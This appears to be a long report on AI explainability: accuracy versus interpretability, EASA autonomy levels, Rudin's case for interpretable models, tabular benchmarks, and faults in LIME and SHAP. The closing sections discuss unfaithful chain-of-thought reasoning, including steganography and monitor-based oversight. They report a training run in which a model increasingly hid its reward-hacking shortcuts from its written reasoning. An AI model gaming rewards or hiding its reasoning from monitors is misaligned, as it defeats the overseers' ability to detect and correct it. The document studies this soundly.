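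The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper on them on 18 August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business group's response, describes a framework based on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the approach but wants it refined. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

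### London's argument for accuracy over explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London questioned whether medicine should insist on explanations at all. He argued that doctors often rely on treatments whose mechanism is unknown, so validated accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain a result. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about seventy years before researchers worked out in the early 1970s how it relieves pain. They could observe that it worked. Trials can establish that a treatment helps even if nobody knows why, while a plausible theory does not guarantee that a treatment will work.

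If this reasoning applies to software, a hospital may serve its patients better with an accurate black box than with a less accurate model it can interpret. But validation then becomes more important. The hospital would need good evidence that the model is accurate for the particular task and for patients like its own, and it could not assume that the model would work elsewhere.

One objection to comparing black-box AI with drugs is that it confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why a particular patient received a diagnosis. A doctor who did not know how aspirin worked still knew why she was prescribing it: her patient was in pain, and aspirin had relieved pain in others. If she accepts a diagnosis from a black box, she may not know why this patient received it. The objection is serious when the software makes the decision, but much weaker when it marks a suspicious area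 on a scan that she can examine herself.

Accuracy is also an average, but clinicians treat individual patients. McDermid and colleagues describe a clinician whose own examination, or a biopsy result the model never received, conflicts with the model's prediction. She cannot decide which to believe just from knowing that the model is right 87% of the time. A counterfactual explanation might help if it is faithful to the model.

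Another objection is that two models can be equally accurate on one set of patients for different reasons, as the ventilator networks were. If a hospital changes its equipment or starts treating a different group of patients, one model may fail while the other keeps working. An explanation can reveal this risk in advance. Someone who agrees with London could answer that testing both models on the new patients would be more reliable, since a post hoc explanation may be wrong. That answer is convincing where such a test is possible, but a hospital often has to decide before it has the data. In that case, even an imperfect explanation is worth having.

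Some critics reject the choice between accuracy and explanation and would allow only interpretable models in critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues would instead have a team weigh performance against explanation, and consider the available explanation methods, when it chooses a model. London's argument matters most if the black box is more accurate, since a hospital loses no accuracy by using an interpretable model that performs equally well.

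### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is a favourable case for London's argument because the task is well defined, later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed, and a radiologist can look at the same image as the software. Researchers in Sweden tested AI-supported screening in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

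Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and the trial found no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clear fall in these cancers would have been stronger evidence that earlier detection was helping women, because screening can raise its detection rate partly by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

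The trial tested the whole screening process, including what radiologists did with the AI's output. If some of them trusted it too much, their mistakes would have counted against the AI group. Neither a laboratory accuracy score nor an explanation of the model could have measured that effect. For a health service considering this system, the trial is better evidence than a chart of which image features the model used. The service could reasonably adopt the system without a full account of how the model processes an image.

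The trial does not show that a different product would perform as well, or that this one would still do so after a major update or with other equipment. Nearly one in five cancers still went undetected at screening, and investigators can't learn from the trial why the system missed a particular tumour. For that, they would need the image, the system's output and a record of what the radiologist did.

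A woman called back for further tests may also want to know why. Her radiologist can answer by showing her the suspicious area, even if nobody can explain how the software found it. A health service could therefore require radiologists to give patients reasons without requiring the software to be interpretable. This would not work if the software made the decision alone, because no radiologist would have formed a view of the image.

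The trial's two groups differed in whether radiologists used AI, so the results don't show whether explanations are useless or whether a better one would have helped radiologists find more cancers. Few developers could run a trial of this size. Clinicians in Norway tested the cerebral palsy tool on nine infants, and a tool for a rare condition may never have enough patients for a precise estimate of its benefit. Developers of such a tool would have to rely more on explanations, close monitoring and checks by specialists.

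### Aviation: explanation and authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from how much authority people give a system. Its AI roadmap describes four broad levels based on the relationship between an AI system and its human user. Level 0 covers non-decisional information, Level 1 human assistance, Level 2 cooperation and collaboration between people and AI, and Level 3 advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent.

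According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency's uses for AI include detecting conflicts between aircraft and helping drones detect and avoid obstacles. The table uses them to show how the need for explanation might change between levels. The examples and the last column are illustrations, not EASA's own classification.

| Level | Example | Who most needs an explanation, and when |
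|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may come too close, and she decides what to do | The controller, before she acts |
| 2 | Software and the controller share the work of keeping aircraft apart | The controller, throughout, so that she can correct the software or take over |
| 3 | A drone avoids an obstacle with no pilot involved | The certifier before use, and the investigator after an accident |

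EASA's concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning (second issue, March 2024) also distinguishes between recipients of explanations. Under its approach, engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to understand the model during development or after an event. Pilots and controllers need information they can use while they work, with detail and timing suited to the task.

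The controller in the first example might need only the predicted paths of the two aircraft and the time left before they come too close. An engineer would want to know which traffic patterns trigger false warnings. An investigator would need a record of what the software received, what it displayed and how the controller responded.

As a system becomes more autonomous, the user's need for explanation can rise and then fall. At Level 2, a controller shares control with the software and needs to follow its actions more closely than at Level 1, where the controller receives occasional warnings. At Level 3, there may be no user present to receive an explanation. Explanation then depends on evidence gathered before use and records kept for later review, so a certifier may need more information even though the operator needs less.

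EASA's levels do not measure possible harm, but Halldale's industry article *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that safety impact is an additional criterion for adjusting assurance requirements. Using both makes sense, because ranking systems by autonomy alone can put a less dangerous system above a more dangerous one. For example, software that sorts maintenance photographs without supervision may have a lot of authority, but its mistakes are easy to correct. Software that only advises a pilot during landing has little authority but could contribute to a crash.

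EASA also warns in its 2026 account of the roadmap that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who must take over from an automated system has to notice the problem, understand the situation and have time to respond. Collision avoidance is an extreme case because a pilot told to climb has seconds to obey, and an explanation of the reasoning could delay her. As with urgent medical software, the assurance has to come from testing beforehand. The pilot still needs training on when to follow the system, and investigators need a record of its instructions.

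EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the part of the EU AI Act that includes Articles 13 (information for deployers) and 14 (human oversight). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules.

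Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, by September 2026, EASA was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. EASA has also released for consultation a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A manufacturer designing a drone with no pilot cannot yet rely on final rules for explanation at that level, but it can decide now what data an investigator would need after a crash and build in the recorder to store it.

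## Choosing a model and an explanation method that meet the requirement

A written requirement lets a team reject some models before building them. If the licensing agency has promised to tell applicants how each missing document affects their wait, it needs either a model that shows this directly or an explanation method that can recover it accurately. Leslie's second and third guidelines cover this choice.

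### Interpretable techniques first

Leslie's standard techniques include linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists, case-based reasoning (which judges a new case by its resemblance to old ones) and generalised additive models. He wants teams to match the technique to the task, the domain's risks, and their data and expertise. In high-impact or safety-critical settings, the need for accountability may make a readable model the overriding priority. Starting with a black box can also waste effort, since a readable model that performs well needs no extra explanation tools.

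Generalised additive models matter most to the debate about accuracy. The agency's linear equation makes every missing document add the same four days. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

forecast = a + f₁(missing documents) + f₂(type of licence) + …

The curve f₁ might stay flat up to one missing document and then jump. Staff can explain any single forecast exactly by reading each input's contribution from its curve. A leading modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research and described in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025).

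Leslie expects interpretable techniques to do well when the inputs are structured and meaningful and when experts can help shape the model. For classifying images, recognising speech or spotting anomalies in video, he expects the most effective models to be opaque, because the inputs can have millions of dimensions.

### Leslie's conditions for a black box

Leslie would allow a black box only if the team has thoroughly considered its impacts and risks in advance and concluded that it is suitable for the use and the domain. Supplementary tools must also explain the system well enough, by the standards of the domain, to mitigate those risks. A team should ask whether a tool will help staff make better-informed judgements, whether it will help the people affected understand the result well enough, and how it might mislead or confuse them.

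He describes four ways to explain a black box. A team can study its internal parts, probe it from outside with post hoc methods, add a second component that puts reasons into words, or calculate counterfactuals. He advises thinking "local-first", because staff and people subject to decisions mostly need explanations of particular results. None of these methods can meet certain requirements, such as the ACPR's level 4, which calls for replication from code and data.

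The team then writes an interpretability action plan covering which explanation strategies it will use, when it will build them, how it will give users and decision subjects clear explanations, when it will check its progress, and who is responsible for each task.

These conditions depend heavily on the team's own judgement. Leslie asks for explanation that is "reasonably sufficient" without setting a threshold, and he doesn't require the team to build an interpretable model for comparison. A team that favours neural networks could nominally meet his conditions without learning how well a simpler model would have done.

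### Seven costs and a rule for weighing them

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that explanation has costs, which they sort into seven kinds. In an example they borrow, a company might drop a smart toaster rather than build one that can explain why it stopped toasting.

| Cost | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Design | Each application, and sometimes each country, needs its own approach to explanation |
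| Lost accuracy | A team rejects a better model because people cannot follow it |
| Decision logs | Storage is expensive, and keeping records can conflict with duties to delete personal data |
| Trade secrets | Disclosure can reveal source code or other protected details |
| Security and other policy aims | Fraudsters can use an explanation to avoid detection |
| Lost flexibility | Giving a reason commits the organisation to applying the same rule next time |
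| Slower innovation | Explanation adds work before a product can reach the market |

Where a team can't put figures on these costs, Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring each one as low, medium or high. Some are costs only to the organisation. For example, a lender that must apply the same rule in later decisions loses flexibility, but its applicants are treated more consistently.

Their rule is to choose the form of explanation that maximises total social benefit less total social cost. If B(e, h) is the benefit of explanation e when the possible harm is h, and c₁ to c₇ are the seven costs, the team looks for the e with the highest net benefit:

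N(e, h) = B(e, h) − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₇)

An invented example shows how this works. A council uses similar software to check parking permit renewals, where a mistake causes a day's delay, and housing benefit claims, where a mistake can cost a tenant her home. It considers three levels of explanation:

- Level A is a published description of the system.
- Level B adds reasons for each decision, which the council gets by running a post hoc method on a black box.
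- Level C is a full account of each decision, read directly from an interpretable model that makes slightly more mistakes.

All the figures are in thousands of pounds a year.

| Use | Level | Benefit | Cost of lost accuracy | Other costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits (low harm) | A | 15 | 0 | 10 | **5** |
| | B | 30 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| | C | 35 | 5 | 90 | −60 |
| Housing benefit (high harm) | A | 60 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
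| | B | 200 | 0 | 40 | **160** |
| | C | 280 | 60 | 90 | 130 |

The council should publish a description of the parking system and give individual reasons for housing decisions. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version of the same argument, requires only that the net benefit remain positive. All three levels of explanation pass this weaker test for housing benefit, so it would not help the council choose.

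Level C is a worse choice than level B only because the interpretable model's extra mistakes cost £60,000. If they cost less than £30,000, level C would be the best choice. The council can find out what they cost only by building both models and comparing them.

### When demanding an explanation does harm

Beaudouin and colleagues generally expect explanation to be worth more as the possible harm grows. But higher stakes do not automatically justify a more interpretable model, because each extra mistake caused by lower accuracy also does more damage. In the council's example, the same slight loss of accuracy costs £5,000 a year for parking and £60,000 a year for housing.

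Their example is money laundering. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of global GDP and that existing controls lead to the seizure of less than 1% of them. Even a small rise in detection could bring enormous benefits. If a bank gives up its best detection model because it can't fully explain how the model works, more criminal money gets through, and the bank's caution harms the victims of the underlying crimes.

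The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that banks are in this position. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a 2018 report from the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, for the claim that explainability holds banks back, and they don't measure how much accuracy banks lose. A bank can also provide less than a full explanation. For example, the French banking group that built a graphical display for its analysts to check alerts could withhold it from customers, some of whom might be laundering money. Customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen are harder to give explanations to, because an explanation that helps them could also help a criminal.

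### Benefits that have no price

The benefits are the weakest numbers in the council's table. A survey might show how many appeals clearer reasons would prevent, but nobody can put a value in pounds on a tenant understanding why the council stopped her benefit payments. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that a team can still list such benefits, score their relative importance and set them beside the costs.

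Scoring makes the benefits visible, but it still allows a large enough saving to outweigh a person's right to an explanation. The law often doesn't allow that. In France, a public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision cannot refuse to explain it on grounds of cost. It must disclose how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, the data and their source, the parameters and their weights in the individual case, and the operations performed. Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that French public bodies therefore appear unable to use convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, without robust explanation tools.

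A team should therefore rule out every option that falls below the legal minimum or the team's own written requirement, and use the net-benefit rule only to choose among the rest. It should also record who benefits and who is harmed, because the net benefit can be positive even when the organisation keeps the savings and a few tenants bear the mistakes.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

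Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that teams rarely need to give up accuracy to get interpretability. She writes that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured, the inputs are meaningful and the team has prepared the data properly.

She draws part of her evidence from her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, which used messy records that included accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret its results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

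She also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences
- anyone with more than three past offences

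The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The longer form also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising a single quantity:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A team can therefore decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

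The comparison shows that COMPAS's performance didn't justify its secrecy, but it doesn't show how well the best black box could perform. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her better evidence is other research that found interpretable methods about as accurate as standard machine learning methods at predicting reoffending.

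Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra analyst time. Companies may disagree, because they can charge for every prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

She suggests two possible laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, milder law would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. A team could adopt this rule voluntarily, and it would fill the gap in Leslie's conditions. The council, for example, would have to measure the accuracy loss that decides between levels B and C.

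### How much accuracy an interpretable model loses on tables

Several studies support Rudin for data in tables. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models had only a limited advantage in accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compares additive models with black boxes, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off.

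A larger and more recent comparison is less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark of 51 data sets, 38 for sorting cases into classes and 13 for predicting numbers. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark's standings for 99 entries as of October 2026. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, rises when a model beats others, and a random forest with default settings scores 1,000. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged over all the data sets.

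| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes, with few inputs | 949 | 34.6% |
| Random forest | No | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| EBM | Yes, curve by curve | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The testers tuned every model except Kumo-Tabular to each data set. EBMs and boosted trees score slightly higher when several tuned versions are combined, but several EBMs combined are harder to interpret than one.

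Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the black-box models of 2018. The EBM beat the random forest and came within about three percentage points of XGBoost. XGBoost would win on about two data sets in three by the usual Elo formula, but often by a small margin. A plain linear model did much worse, so a team that tries only logistic regression may wrongly conclude that interpretability requires a large loss of performance.

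Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. A team gives it past cases and their results, and it predicts new cases without further training. It therefore has no task-specific coefficients or curves to inspect. In June 2025, tuned LightGBM was on average 9.0% behind the best method, and by October 2026 the gap had nearly doubled because better foundation models had joined the benchmark. Foundation models still held the top places in November, with LimiX-2-1016 in the lead, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

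They also keep their lead on harder tests. Cheng and colleagues report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes predictions for later periods and for groups missing from the training data. On its 98 classification data sets, the average gap to the best method was 9.7% for Kumo-Tabular, 23.3% for tuned XGBoost and 32.2% for tuned linear models.

The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy can no longer be dismissed for tabular data, although its size depends on the task. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but fall behind when the result depends on complex combinations of inputs. An additive model of benefit claims could miss a pattern that appears only when a tenant is young, has recently moved and is paid weekly. Newer designs may reduce the loss of accuracy.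 *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on two data sets but trailed another black-box model on a third.

A better benchmark score does not always mean better decisions, because TabArena often scores the probabilities a model gives, which can improve without changing any decision. Benchmarks also use fixed data, so they do not measure the advantage Rudin found in New York, where readable models helped her team correct the data. To get some of the benefits of both kinds of model, a team can use an interpretable model to clean the data, then check whether a black box trained on the cleaned data does better.

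To decide which interpretable models to try, a team can use the study by Billa and colleagues, which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets but included no black boxes. For predicting numbers, the best methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set did not predict which method would perform best on it. A council sorting claims into "pay" and "refuse" should therefore try several. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

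### Images, speech and text

Additive models need data in columns, which photographs don't have. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still believes designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy, but TabArena's results can't confirm this because they cover only tabular data. A team working with images should expect to lose some accuracy until its own tests show otherwise.

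The usual post hoc method for images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. A map can show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

A saliency map can be enough to find a fault. Rudin recounts how a network trained on chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which identified the equipment, not the patient's lungs. A map that highlighted the word would alert an engineer at once. Saliency maps would be far less useful to a patient, who needs to know why the highlighted part of her lung suggests disease.

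Teams can sometimes split the task. For example, a neural network could measure the size and density of a lump, and a short scoring table could turn the measurements into a recommendation. A doctor could check the measurements against the image and read the table herself. Beaudouin and colleagues expect hybrid systems of this general kind, which combine machine learning with rules, to make the trade-off less severe. Tasks involving text are harder to split this way, and a language model's own account of its reasoning has separate problems.

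### How a post hoc explanation goes wrong

A team that chooses a black-box model has to rely on explanations that may not match it. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that reproduced everything the model computed would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original.

For example, suppose the licensing agency's neural network forecasts 31 days for an applicant with two missing documents, and gives these forecasts for copies of her application that differ only in how many documents are missing.

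| Missing documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in days | 11 | 11 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The network has learned that staff set aside any application with two or more gaps. LIME explains the forecast by fitting a straight line to nearby copies. If it uses all five copies, weighted equally here for simplicity, the line rises by six days per missing document. If it uses only the copies with one, two or three missing, the line rises by ten. Because of this sensitivity, which Leslie warns about, the agency could tell the same applicant either figure, depending on a setting she will never see.

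Both figures are also unfaithful, because sending one document would save her 20 days and sending the other as well would save nothing more. The agency wouldn't discover this by checking how well each line fits, since both account for 75% of the variation in the forecasts they cover. A counterfactual would be better here: "If you send one of the two documents, the forecast falls to 11 days."

An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in her data. A simpler model that uses race might match its predictions closely but wrongly explain that a man will be arrested because he is black. She thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they approximated COMPAS with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended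 on race.

SHAP avoids some of LIME's problems but has one of its own. To measure what a fact contributes, it compares predictions with and without that fact, for every combination of the others. With 15 facts, there are 32,768 (2¹⁵) combinations. A model can't usually run with a fact missing, so SHAP fills the gap with a value from another case. Leslie points out that this treats the facts as independent. SHAP might give a 19-year-old loan applicant someone else's 20 years of employment, and the explanation would depend partly on the model's prediction for a person who could not exist.

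Choosing an explanation method also involves trade-offs. In the ratings by Sovrano and colleagues, LIME scored 1 out of 5 for stability, well below SHAP. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scored 5 for naming only factors that matter but 1 for stability, because repeated runs can suggest different changes. Two applicants with identical files might therefore get different advice, and both pieces of advice could be correct.

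Rudin concludes that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. That conclusion is fair for an applicant, who can't check an explanation and may spend months acting on bad advice, but it is too strict for an engineer, who can treat each explanation as a lead and check it.

### What to test before relying on an explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor can detect an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. The researchers want teams to test each method rigorously on a specific use, and to treat it as only a potential diagnostic until then. The use must be specific enough to test, such as finding out whether an image classifier recognises one object by relying on the presence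 of another, rather than a vague goal like "building trust".

For the licensing agency, the specific use is telling an applicant what would shorten her wait. It could run five tests:

1. Change each factor the explanation names, and check that the forecast moves by roughly the stated amount.
2. Change the factors it leaves out, and check that the forecast barely moves.
3. Repeat the explanation with different random samples and definitions of "nearby", and for almost identical applications, and check that the advice stays the same.
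4. Train a copy of the network on artificial data with a known rule, such as the jump at two missing documents, and check that the method reveals the rule.
5. Give the explanations to people like the applicants, and check that they can say what to do next.

The first three tests correspond to properties that Sovrano and colleagues define: no false positives, no false negatives and stability. The fourth matters because the agency rarely knows what its real network has learned. The fifth can show when people misread an accurate explanation.

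The agency should set the pass marks before it sees the results, and write them into the requirement. It might require, for instance, that in 95 of 100 test cases the changed forecast falls within two days of the value predicted from the explanation. The cases should include many long waits and unusual applications, since an average over routine ones could hide the failures that matter most. The agency should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the network.

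If LIME fails, the agency can try a counterfactual method, promise applicants less, or change the model. It can promise less only if the law allows it and the people who need the explanation accept it. Changing the model may be easiest here. An additive model could learn the jump at two missing documents in its curve, and staff could read the applicant's 20-day saving directly from that curve.

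## General-purpose models whose use is not known at the design stage

If LIME gives the licensing agency unreliable explanations, the agency can replace its network with a model that staff can read. But an organisation that rents a large language model from a supplier usually can't inspect or rebuild it. The supplier can, but doesn't know what its customers will use the model for.

Suppose a council uses one language model to draft recycling leaflets and to recommend whether to stop a tenant's housing benefit. Staff can spot and fix a clumsy leaflet without knowing how the model produced it. The tenant could lose her home, so she needs reasons she can dispute. The two tasks differ in domain, impact, data and audience, so the supplier can't choose one level of explanation that suits both.

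Agents make the context even harder to fix in advance. In an agent, a model carries out a task in many steps, using other software to look up records, send messages or change files. If a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, even the council may not know beforehand which records the agent will open. The tenant might then need to know why the agent consulted an old fraud file, as well as why it recommended stopping her payments. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself*, an article on legal duties to explain, that the ICO and Turing guidance of 2020 did not foresee agents, but they think organisations can still use it to decide what to ask suppliers.

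### Dividing the duties

European law puts the duty to explain a decision on the organisation that made it, even if another company built the technology. Evans and colleagues say the AI Act does this because only the deployer has the context to understand the system's role in the decision. But they warn that major vendors may refuse to give deployers more detail about a model, leaving them to decide whether to accept the risk.

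There is often a company between the two that builds a product on the supplier's model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for such companies. A council that builds its own agent may take on a provider's duties in addition to its duties as a deployer.

The table divides the work according to who has the information.

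| What needs explaining | Who can explain it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do and where it tends to fail | Model provider | Test results and documentation |
| How the model's internal computation produced an output | Model provider, as far as anyone can | Inspection of the model's internals |
| Which instructions, documents and tools the model had | Whoever built the system, or the deployer | Configuration records and logs |
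| How the output affected the decision | Deployer | Case notes and the reviewer's reasons |

The council can give the tenant most of what she needs: which documents the model received, what it recommended and why a caseworker agreed. It can't explain how the model turned those documents into a recommendation, and the model's supplier may not know either.

### What a deployer can still specify

The simplest way to reduce the problem is to limit what the model does. The model could find the tenant's income and rent in her documents, and the council could then calculate her benefit with a published formula. The caseworker could check both figures against the documents and use the formula to explain the result. The council would need an account of the model's reasoning only to investigate why the model misread a document.

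Where the model has to do more, the council can specify its sources. For example, it could allow the system to use only the tenant's file and the current benefit rules, and require it to show the passage behind each factual statement. This lets the caseworker check the statements, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on those passages.

The council should also keep a log of the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received, each action it took, its output and any changes staff made. Evans and colleagues recommend logging throughout a system's life and writing information-sharing duties into vendor contracts. For a rented model, the contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the version, because the council's earlier test results may not hold for the new one.

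Human review needs to be specified in as much detail as the other terms. European regulators expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Evans and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for buying such tools, which is to save staff time or use less experienced staff. A council that allows two minutes per claim is probably not providing meaningful review, even if its policy requires it.

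None of these measures would necessarily reveal a fault in what the model has learned. Evans and colleagues describe a hospital triage model that rated patients with asthma as at low risk from pneumonia. Fewer of these patients had died, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the mistake because the model consisted of readable rules. A hospital using a language model couldn't find such a rule by reading, so somebody would have to think of asthma and test pairs of records that differ only in whether the patient has it.

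### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The council's model might write that the tenant's income rose in March, that the rise takes her over the limit, and that the council should therefore stop her payments. A caseworker can check whether these statements are true, but not whether they are the reasons for the recommendation.

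*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful and a kind of test for each.

| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | The model has already arrived at an answer, and the text gives plausible reasons for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it |
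| Scaffolding | Producing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, then check whether performance falls as expected |
| Steganography | The choice or order of words carries hidden information | Reword the text without changing its meaning, then check whether performance falls |

The council could run the cue test itself. It would submit each claim twice, the second time with a note that a senior officer expects a refusal. If the recommendation changes, the note probably influenced it, although the council should repeat each version because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The faithfulness rate is then:

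changed answers whose reasoning mentions the note ÷ all changed answers

If the note changes 50 recommendations and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the rate is 20%. The other 40 tenants would receive reasons that leave out what changed their result.

Published estimates of how often models reveal that they used a hint vary widely. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that they did so in only 1–20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). That 2026 paper also reports that Young (2026) found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% among 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Young's study appears to be *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested a wide range of open-weight models because earlier work had concentrated on proprietary models or a single open family. The higher figures don't show that reasoning became more faithful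 between 2025 and 2026, because the studies covered different models.

The models Young tested ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, but training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. A council therefore can't assume that a larger model explains itself more accurately. A detailed explanation isn't a good sign either, since *Lie to Me* cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer. Accuracy tests can also miss a drop in faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which a common form of training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

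*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne and others, provides more favourable evidence. It tested 18 leading models and found that their explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will do. An auditor who wants to know how a system will treat similar claims could use such explanations even if some were wrong. The tenant, however, has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is wrong.

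Davies and Bearman are mainly interested in a different use of written reasoning, monitoring models for harmful behaviour. They cite OpenAI's statement that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents behind a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had it been running. Monitoring needs less faithfulness than explaining a decision does, because one revealing sentence can be enough to stop an agent, even if the rest is misleading.

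Neither use is possible if the model stops writing down its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. Press reports suggested that its design lets it do more of its computation internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

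Customers can't easily compare suppliers on any of this. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report it systematically in its safety reports. Developers also have reason to withhold raw reasoning, since rivals could train models on it and it can contain dangerous information. If a supplier shows only a summary, the council has to trust the summary as well as the reasoning.

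### How a penalty made reasoning less informative

A developer might try to improve a model's reasoning by penalising any reasoning that reveals bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident. During a training run, Google penalised the model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

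The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. A reader who saw only the reasoning might have concluded from the drop in shortcut-related words that the model was behaving better.

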